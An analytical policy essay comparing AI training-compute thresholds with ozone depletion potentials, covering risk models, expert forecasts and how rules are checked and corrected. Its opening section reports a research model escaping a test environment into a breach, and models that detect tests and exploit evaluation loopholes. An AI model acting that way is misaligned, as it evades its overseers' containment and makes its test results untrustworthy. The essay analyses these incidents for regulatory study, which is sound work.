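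Capability was one of the causes in July, since a model that couldn't find and exploit security flaws would have stayed inside the test environment. But OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and its shared infrastructure had vulnerabilities. Monitoring also failed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The behaviour behind the breach had emerged by May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI concluded that alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers want) had failed as much as security. Its technical report adds that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

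That last claim suits OpenAI, because it implies that customers were never at similar risk. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore can't confirm what happened in May and June, when better monitoring might have prevented the breach.

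Dividing the blame for the breach into percentages wouldn't work. If the breach needed a capable model, a flaw in the isolation and a failure of monitoring, then removing any one of them would have prevented it. By that test, each would be responsible for the whole breach, and the shares would add up to 300 percent. It would be more useful to estimate how much each possible change would lower the chance of another breach. That would take many comparable runs that vary the model and the controls separately.

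The incidents show that capability alone was not enough to cause harm. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models used their skills on a fictional company. After its August incident, AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them, none of which made the models less capable. It then resumed most of its testing.

A regulator ranking models by scale would also have had little reason to watch the July model more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the July model, a research model that mainly drove the breach, as comparable in scale to Sol, and Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. But scale isn't the same as training compute, and the breach wasn't a controlled comparison.

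### Loss of control

Neither incident was a lasting loss of human control, and no such loss has ever happened. To estimate how often an event happens, a researcher needs to know how many times it has happened and how many opportunities there were for it. Researchers could estimate a rate for smaller incidents, like those of July and August, but only if they also knew how many similar runs had gone without incident. Even a good estimate would describe one period's models under that period's controls, and both keep changing.

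Testing can put an upper limit on a model's chance of failure, but the limit is often too high to be reassuring. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of misbehaving in one run is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, that is 0.3 percent, so a company that then used the model a million times could still see 3,000 failures. Most would presumably be minor, but the test wouldn't show what share might be catastrophic.

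The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, repeating that test will narrow the interval without correcting the error in the estimate.

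Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't or how often it will. A model that copies itself to another machine during a test can do so, but one that fails may only have needed more computation, since AISI's researchers found that using more computation when running a model raised many scores. An evaluation can also show that a model sometimes breaks its instructions under certain conditions, but not how often it will do so under others. The July breach was informative because OpenAI hadn't designed the test to look for it, but it doesn't establish a rate either.

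Estimating marginal risk doesn't help much with loss of control. In biology or hacking, an analyst can subtract what attackers could do without AI. The risk of an AI escaping human control doesn't exist without AI, so the baseline is zero and the whole risk is marginal. Kapoor and colleagues leave AI takeover out of their analysis and call the scenarios speculative. Loss of control also needs no human attacker, so the number of people who want to do harm doesn't limit it as it limits misuse.

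### Why chlorine is simpler

The chlorine from a kilogram of CFC-11 has the same effect on ozone whether it came from a hospital's refrigerator or from a factory that was breaking the law, so an ODP doesn't need a term for the owner's intentions. But two copies of the same AI model can do very different amounts of harm, depending on who uses them and what defenses they face.

Intentions and resources are hard to forecast, but they may change less than capabilities do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale. A successful run costs $168, so money is hardly an obstacle. AISI's researchers, quoted by Mathur, say an attacker would also have to deal with the model's safeguards and the developer's monitoring, gain a first foothold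 in the network, and avoid or act faster than any security team.

The harms from different models are hard to add up because the harm from each depends on what else an attacker could use. Suppose two companies release open models with the same dangerous ability. The first release may add a lot of risk, but the second adds much less, because anyone who wanted the ability already has it. Reversing the order of release would reverse the blame, with no change in either model. By contrast, a second tonne of CFCs destroys almost as much ozone as the first, so the damage from each producer's tonnes can be added together.

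Safeguards can change how much harm a model causes without changing its underlying ability. A developer that keeps control of a model can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, the developer can't reliably do any of this, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can remove safety training by training the model further. A closed model and an open model with the same test scores can therefore pose quite different risks.

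Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could run the searches too and repair what they found. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically. The AISI results make the second assumption look less safe, though AISI also says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws. If defenders adopt a new model faster than attackers do, greater capability could even reduce the harm from hacking. A regulator therefore can't assume that harm always rises with capability.

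Society's preparedness also changes how much damage a given attack does. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, years of underinvestment have left British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. Among large organisations, 88 percent of the incidents in the NCSC's annual report began through four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. After Zero Energy, Haigh gave the familiar advice to repair flaws within hours, take unneeded systems off the internet, and keep backups that work. An organisation that did all of this would face less risk from the same models.

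Attackers look for another route when a defender closes one, and defenders change their networks when they read about a new kind of attack. A measured relation between capability and harm could therefore become outdated because people had acted on it. The reactions that destroy ozone don't change in response to the Montreal Protocol, but the contrast is a matter of degree, since the number of skin cancers also depends on how people behave.

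## Has anyone modelled the whole chain from compute to catastrophe?

No published model appears to estimate the expected harm from a single training run based on the number of operations it uses. Several researchers have quantified parts of the chain, some from compute to powerful AI and others from AI capabilities to deaths or financial losses. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan connected compute to catastrophe in a single set of equations, but he took the probability of catastrophe from another group's scenario.

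### Compute without harm, and harm without compute

The best-known forecast from compute is Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors", written in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used biology to make rough guesses at how much training compute it would take to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A brain might do the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives about 10^9 seconds by age 32, which gives 10^24 operations. The estimate for all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution is about 10^41. Cotra weighted these and several guesses in between, projected how fast chips and algorithms would improve, and got a median date of around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

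Her forecast ends with the arrival of transformative AI. Tom Davidson later used similar inputs to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of human cognitive work to all of it. Neither forecast includes a probability of harm.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, also for Open Philanthropy, has the opposite gap. He multiplied his probabilities for six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first three are that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65 percent), that people have strong incentives to build them (80 percent), and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 percent). The last three are that some systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent), that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power (40 percent), and that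 this loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his total from 5 percent to more than 10. Reviewers who estimated the same six steps gave totals from far below 1 percent to more than 70 percent. The total is a product of six numbers, so small shifts in all of them can change it a lot. Lowering each by a fifth would cut it from 5 percent to 1.3. Training compute isn't among the inputs. A limit on compute might make the first step less likely, but Carlsmith gives no way to work out by how much.

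### From chips to catastrophe

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The installed compute of AI labs (K) doubles every six months, and the labs spend a share of it (x) on making models more capable. Capability (F) rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

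speed = φ(F) × √(xK)

Better models do research faster, so φ(F) grows tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the speed. The next equation gives the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows every month and reduces both dangers. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

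A regulator can use these equations to estimate what a limit would achieve. By Gan's figures, if every lab cut capability research from 50 to 49 percent of its compute, takeoff would last 0.11 months longer and the probability of catastrophe would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. A common rule that slowed all the labs enough to lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 69 would reduce the probability from 75 percent to 4.1 percent.

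Gan calibrated the model to numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not to any measurement of danger. He scaled the hazard so that development at full speed ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time, a number the group had used in a worked example. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a system of outside safety assessments would lower the probability to 40 percent, which is also the group's number. Gan describes the results as a scenario and not an estimate, and repeats the main calculation with 25 percent in place of 75.

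Whether slowing development raises or lowers total risk depends on Gan's assumptions. Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. Gan shows that if all the danger came from models in use, and was the same at every level of capability, cutting research compute would raise the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also finds that a monthly ceiling on risk can make the leading country safer but the world as a whole less safe, because a rival country catches up while both have very capable models.

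The productivity of safety research matters a great deal in these models, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. In his scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. No policy can keep both promises if the true productivity is below 0.57 times his fitted value.

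Gan's K also differs from the quantity in the law. It covers all of a lab's chips, including those that serve customers, while legal thresholds apply to the operations behind one model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development and customers. To use Gan's equations for a cap of 10^26 operations, a regulator would have to know how much the cap reduced total research compute, and a lab could respond by doing more experiments with models just below the cap.

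### From capabilities to an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute started from capabilities instead. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked them to estimate the risk again, assuming that language models had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rises from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent under several of these assumptions. Taken at face value, that is at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (1.2 percent of 100,000).

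This covers everything from capability to harm in one step. It includes the number of attackers and the state of the defences, but only as those 46 people imagined them. It also leaves out compute, so a regulator would still need to estimate the chance that a model trained with 10^26 operations has these capabilities, and training compute predicts performance on particular tasks poorly.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tested some forecasters by asking them to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a biology laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that general forecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak. They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak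 would double. This is a rough dose-response relation, though it comes from judgement. A less than proportional rise makes sense if many of the obstacles to an attack lie outside the laboratory. The forecasts also converged after the participants had seen the trial results and one another's answers. They had persuaded each other, but this doesn't show that their forecasts were right.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attacks per year, chance of success and casualties per successful attack, and splits the chance of success into five stages. An attacker has to complete all five, so their probabilities multiply. Two stages mainly need information, and the other three need physical work or hands-on skill. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker without AI has a 50 percent chance at each informational stage and a 10 percent chance at each of the others. The overall chance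 of success is then 1 in 4,000. A model that made both informational stages certain would raise it to 1 in 1,000, and AI could raise it further only by helping with the other three stages. The framework assigns no values to the number of biological attacks or the casualties, so it doesn't produce an expected number of deaths.

### From test scores to financial losses

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI have gone furthest in connecting a measurement of AI to an amount of harm. They began with one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company and now has to create working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent. Cybersecurity experts then estimated its chance with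 the help of a language model. They did this for five puzzles from Cybench, a test of hacking ability, each time assuming that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve everything in Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those experts for misreading the questions. The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. The table gives the final answers to four of the questions.

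| Time the fastest human team needed | Chance of success, group A | Chance of success, group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

For the hardest of these puzzles, group A thought AI would add at least 30 percentage points to the baseline, while group B thought it would add 8. Both groups had the same facts about the model, but group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is much messier than a puzzle and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. More puzzles wouldn't settle this, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because the experts disagree about what success at puzzles implies.

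*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. Scores on two hacking tests determine how much AI changes each factor. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different experts.

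In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it lowered the expected loss. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' assessment that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to their tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

Where the researchers could compare estimates, the human experts' figures for the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the language model's. Their estimates of the chance of completing each step of an attack were mostly similar, with an average difference of under 6 percent. The gap came from quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the language model's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another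 most about these quantities. The calculation leaves out any new defences that companies might adopt. Murray and colleagues publish the figures so that others can say where they disagree, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Checking the models

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that models of AI catastrophe can't be checked against past events, as flood models can. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. They add that models of AI risk probably underestimate the total, since each covers only a few of the ways things could go wrong. They would rather have several imperfect models than one, because even if two models gave very different estimates of yearly losses, they might agree on which of two safeguards prevents more of those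 losses, which would be useful to know.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of disasters to learn from. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident into component failures and human errors, estimated a probability for each, and combined them. This works if engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can do so many things that nobody can list every way it might cause harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Wisakanto and colleagues propose a more systematic way to look for harms. An assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to do, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system, and records the assumptions in a workbook. This produces risk levels in broad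 bands, but no overall probability of catastrophe.

### How errors multiply

Multiplying uncertain numbers is harmless when the errors are small. Suppose that three inputs are each known to within a factor of 1.2, with 95 percent confidence, and that their errors are independent. (These numbers are assumed, and kinder than the real errors in most ODPs.) The errors combine in the same way as those in an ODP, but on a logarithmic scale:

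e^√(3 × (ln 1.2)²) ≈ 1.4

Now suppose that the links from compute to capability, from capability to successful attacks, and from attacks to total harm are known to within factors of 3, 10 and 30. These numbers are assumed too:

e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 30)²) ≈ 70

If the central estimate were 1,000 deaths, the range would be about 730 to 1,370 in the first case and 14 to 70,000 in the second. Perfect knowledge of the link from compute to capability would reduce the factor in the second case only from 70 to 61, while perfect knowledge of the last link would reduce it to 13.

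Most models of AI risk make the convenient assumption of independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so someone who underestimates one ability may well underestimate the other. If all three errors were in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 3 × 10 × 30, or 900.

Wide errors also raise the mean above the median. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1 percent above the median in the first example and about ten times the median in the second. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean loss was higher than three-quarters of the losses in their distribution. Bates concludes in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe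 from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. His approach may well describe the typical case better, but a regulator who wants to reduce expected harm needs the mean, which depends heavily on the extreme values that experts know least about.

### Are the probabilities any use?

Asking experts directly for the probability of catastrophe removes the need to multiply probabilities, but the experts still disagree. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Language models gave a mean of 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence that they are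 right, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing and may be repeating the same opinions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion, but an AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no tested theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement. No one can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a number makes speculation look like evidence.

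The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If a government values each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and the rule is worth its cost when the yearly risk is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Stating the number at least lets others challenge it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly argues that a numerical forecast is much easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly". This argument is good for forecasts about hacking, where losses accumulate every year. It is weaker for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could use the outcome to correct them.

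The reply shows that a government has to act on some probability. It doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the reply while still preferring policies that make sense across a wide range of risks. The example also assumes that the rule would halve the risk, but nobody knows how much a limit on training compute would reduce it. If the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth adopting only when the yearly risk was above 1 percent. The median expert's estimate of 1.5 percent with the more capable models would then justify the rule, but the estimate of 0.3 percent without them would not.

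## What does a metric lose when its link to harm is conjectural?

Governments use the ozone depletion potential (ODP), and the atmospheric science behind it, for five purposes: to decide how far to cut, to exchange one chemical for another, to check whether the cuts worked, to find and repair violations, and to correct their own numbers. Training compute has no measured link to harm, which affects some of these purposes much more than others. For example, a regulator can detect an undeclared training run without knowing how dangerous it is, but can't say what would make up for the violation.

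### Setting the level

To decide how deep the cuts should be, negotiators needed more than the ratios between gases. They had to know how much chlorine the stratosphere could hold without a hole opening, and how fast the chlorine would leave. Benedick put the safe level at 2 parts per billion, three times the natural level. Suppose chlorine stands at 3 parts per billion, of which 0.67 is natural, and all the rest comes from gases with CFC-11's lifetime of 52 years. If emissions stop completely, the time to reach 2 parts per billion is:

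52 × ln((3 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67)) ≈ 29 years

To stay at that level afterwards, the world could emit each year only as much as breaks down, which is 1.33/52, or about 0.026 parts per billion. The real atmosphere contains many gases with different lifetimes, but scientists can do the same calculation for each and add up the results.

The preamble of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) sets the ultimate objective of eliminating emissions of ozone-depleting substances, which made it easier to choose a limit. A government that means to end a practice only has to believe that the harm exceeds the cost of the substitutes. How steeply the harm rises with emissions matters mainly for the schedule. Few people propose to end all AI training, so a regulator has to choose an intermediate limit on compute, and that choice depends most on how steeply the harm rises.

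The published reasons for the two compute thresholds refer mostly to the state of the technology in 2023. In a Q&A on the AI Act that December, the European Commission explained that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough and that they could pose systemic risks. That is a reason to examine the models, but it isn't an estimate of harm. The American executive order set 10^26 as an interim figure, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. No model known at the time had used that much compute. Neither document contains an estimate of harm, though officials may have had estimates that they didn't publish.

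Heim and Koessler treat the right compute threshold as an open question because the risk from models at different amounts of compute is so uncertain. In an example with invented figures, testing a model costs $5 million, and the regulator wants to test every model where testing would prevent at least that much expected harm. To find the threshold, the regulator has to guess how much harm a test prevents at 10^25 FLOP and how quickly that amount grows with compute.

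| Harm prevented grows with | Threshold if a test at 10^25 prevents $100,000 of harm | Threshold if it prevents $1 million | Threshold if it prevents $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the square root of compute | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| compute | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| the square of compute | 7.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, and both legal thresholds fall inside that range. A regulator could defend either legal threshold as reasonable, but couldn't show why it was better than the other. In other fields, courts have struck down limits because the regulator had made no adequate finding of harm.

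### Exchanging one item for another

Countries can trade one CFC for another because scientists know roughly how much ozone each gas destroys. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm per operation used to train a protein model, a chatbot or a hacking agent.

The executive order did contain something like an exchange rate. Companies had to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, used about 10^24 operations according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. A lower threshold makes sense if biological models can be dangerous at a smaller scale, but the factor of exactly 1,000 looks like it was chosen by judgement rather than measured.

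Could researchers work out a better ratio? The ODPs of the main CFCs are fairly reliable because many errors affect both gases equally and cancel. Something similar might happen with two AI models of the same kind. The previous section's example assumed uncertainties of a factor of 3 from compute to capability, 10 from capability to successful attacks, and 30 from attacks to total harm. If two chatbots face the same attackers and the same defences, the errors in the last two links cancel. The ratio between their expected harms is then uncertain by a factor of about 5:

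e^(√2 × ln 3) ≈ 5

A protein model and a hacking agent attract different attackers, who face different defences. If no errors cancel, the factor is about 400:

e^(√2 × ln 70) ≈ 400

Those numbers depend heavily on the assumptions behind them, but they suggest that a regulator could compare two chatbots more easily than it could put biological and cyber risk on a common scale. The treaty's negotiators had a milder version of this problem with bromine, and they didn't allow swaps between halons and CFCs.

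A tonne of CFC-11 also stays CFC-11 after regulators count it, but a chatbot can become a hacking agent once a user gives it the right tools and instructions, with little or no further training. Even if regulators had a separate weight for each kind of model, they often couldn't tell which one to use when they counted a model's training operations.

Current laws avoid the worst effects of this loss because they don't let a company offset extra training compute for one model by using less for another. The loss matters much more for a treaty that gives each country a total compute allowance. A country could stay within its allowance while moving all its compute from weather forecasting to automated hacking.

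### Checking whether the rule worked

Judging the Montreal Protocol by the Antarctic ozone hole alone would suggest that the treaty succeeded in 2025 and failed in 2026. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 9.6 million square miles from 7 September to 13 October, according to NOAA (2026).

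Scientists could explain the difference because they measure the causes separately. In August and September 2026, the large-scale weather waves that rise from the lower atmosphere were especially weak. These waves usually disrupt the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. With less disruption, the vortex grew larger, and so did the area cold enough to form the clouds on which chlorine becomes active.

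Paul Newman, who led the "world avoided" simulation, estimates that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20 percent of its average area, if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. He also estimated, according to NASA, that the 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier. The estimated benefit was therefore similar for the large hole of 2026 and the small one of 2025.

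Nobody can observe how large the 2026 hole would have been with the chlorine levels of 2000, so these figures depend on a model of the atmosphere. But scientists can test the model on other years, when both the weather and the chlorine levels were different. The figures also compare the present with the actual chlorine peak, which would have been higher without a treaty.

It's hard to think of an observation that would show as clearly whether a compute threshold works. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without the threshold and half that with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 percent without the threshold and 95 percent with it, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from ten such years. It would take about 600 years without a catastrophe before that record was 20 times as likely with the threshold as without it. A catastrophe wouldn't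 settle the question either, since one could still happen even if the threshold had halved the risk.

Smaller incidents happen more often, and researchers might learn something by comparing models trained with just over 10^26 operations with models trained with just under. The two groups should be much alike, but only developers of models above the threshold have the legal duties. If the duties prevent incidents, the incident rate should drop at the threshold. But there may be too few models near the threshold for this to work, and developers can choose to stop just short of it. California also requires incident reports only for models above its threshold, so the state won't have the same information about the others. The legislature could fix this by requiring reports on a sample of smaller models.

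Heim and Koessler have a more modest aim for compute thresholds. They want regulators to be able to see the risks from the largest models, and companies to spend enough on understanding them. A regulator can check this directly by recording how often a required test finds a danger that the developer had missed, and what the developer changes as a result. From that record, the regulator could tell whether the threshold had produced useful information, but not how much harm the information had prevented.

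### Finding and repairing violations

Countries had agreed to end almost all production of CFC-11 by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues warned that emissions had risen anyway. They could tell because CFC-11 leaves the atmosphere at a roughly known rate. In round numbers, if the air holds 5.2 million tonnes and the lifetime is 52 years, 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the amount in the air then falls by only 30,000 tonnes, somebody must have released the difference:

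100,000 − 30,000 = 70,000 tonnes

If the true lifetime were 45 years, the answer would be about 86,000 tonnes. That error would be nearly the same from year to year, so it couldn't cause a sudden rise, but changes in the winds could, which is partly why scientists wanted evidence about the source.

Dreyfus and colleagues report that, a year later, researchers traced about 60 percent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions, plus or minus 40 percentage points, to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring elsewhere detected no significant increase, but it doesn't cover every region. The treaty's technical panel concluded that manufacturers were probably using newly made CFC-11 in insulating foam. Emissions dropped substantially during 2018 and 2019. The treaty's science panel then assessed the episode in the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* by Chipperfield, Hegglin and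 colleagues (2021). In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used air measurements to help confirm that China had phased out CFC-12.

The system still has gaps. At their meeting in November 2026, governments couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have too few, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They also discussed a continuing mismatch between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount in the air. They asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements, but didn't require them to.

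ODPs become useful again when a country wants to make up for a violation. Dreyfus and colleagues propose that it could destroy old gas that would otherwise leak from equipment and buildings, and use ODPs to work out how much. For an illegal release of 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, the amounts would be:

| Gas to destroy | Tonnes, using the treaty's ODP | Tonnes, using a newer ODP |
| --- | --- | --- |
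| CFC-12 | 10,000 | 13,300 |
| HCFC-22 | 182,000 | 263,000 |
| Halon-1301 | 1,000 | 660 |

The choice of ODP matters, because a country that used the treaty's value to decide how much HCFC-22 to destroy would fall about 30 percent short. But the uncertainty has known limits, so a cautious government could require a margin to cover it. It could also ask for proof that the old gas would otherwise have leaked.

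An offset repairs the ozone layer in the long run without helping the people whom the extra radiation has already harmed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the unexpected CFC-11 emissions would cause 31,600 to 59,800 additional cases of skin cancer in the United States, and 170 to 340 deaths. (Dreyfus and colleagues elsewhere give nearly 60,000 deaths, apparently a confusion with the number of cases.)

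A regulator does not need a theory of harm to find an undeclared training run. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 100,000 A100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. A cloud company would know who had rented them. A developer with its own data centre is harder to check, because evidence of a training run does not reach distant monitoring stations the way CFC-11 does on the wind. Inspectors would have to look at chip purchases, electricity use or the developer's own records.

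The missing link to harm matters when a developer has to make up for breaking a cap. If the developer trained a forbidden model with 10^26 operations, cancelling another run of the same size would offset the compute, but the model would still exist. Deleting it would be better, though the developer would keep whatever its staff had learned from the run. The option of deletion makes AI easier to deal with than CFCs, which nobody can collect from the air. But deletion no longer works once other people have copied the model, and a regulator has no way to calculate how much compute the developer should give up elsewhere to compensate for the added risk.

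### Correcting the numbers

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, governments can adjust ODPs on the basis of regular scientific assessments. They must have six months' notice of a proposal and try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote.

The annexes of *The Montreal Protocol* (1987) still contain several outdated values. Their weights for CFC-13, CFC-114 and CFC-115 are about twice the latest values from Tuffnell and colleagues.

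These errors have a limited effect. If a country uses only one gas in a group, a 50 percent cut in its ODP-weighted total is a 50 percent cut in tonnes, because the same weight applies to the baseline and the limit. The weight matters only when the country changes its mix of gases. It hardly matters once the limit reaches zero, and countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Governments may reasonably have decided that more accurate weights weren't worth another negotiation.

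The exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products has been more serious. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments assumed only 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape. It projects that 3.6 percent will escape from 2024 to 2100 without new measures. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

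Compute rules have similar gaps, such as leaving out the teacher model's compute in distillation. But nobody can convert that omission into years or deaths, so lawmakers can't tell whether closing the gap is urgent.

On paper, the European Commission can correct its threshold more easily than governments can revise an ODP. It adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Because this standard is tied to the technology, the Commission could apply it correctly without knowing whether the new threshold was safer than the old one.

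Heim and Koessler explain why it is unclear even which way to correct the threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. But as computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to train models above the threshold, which increases the cost of regulation and is a reason to raise it. It might also need raising if experience shows that models just above it are harmless, or if society gets better at coping with attacks. To balance these reasons, the Commission would have to compare the harm from models the threshold misses with the burden of regulating the ones it catches. The direction is obvious for ODPs. If a gas turns out to destroy half as much ozone as people thought, its weight should be halved.

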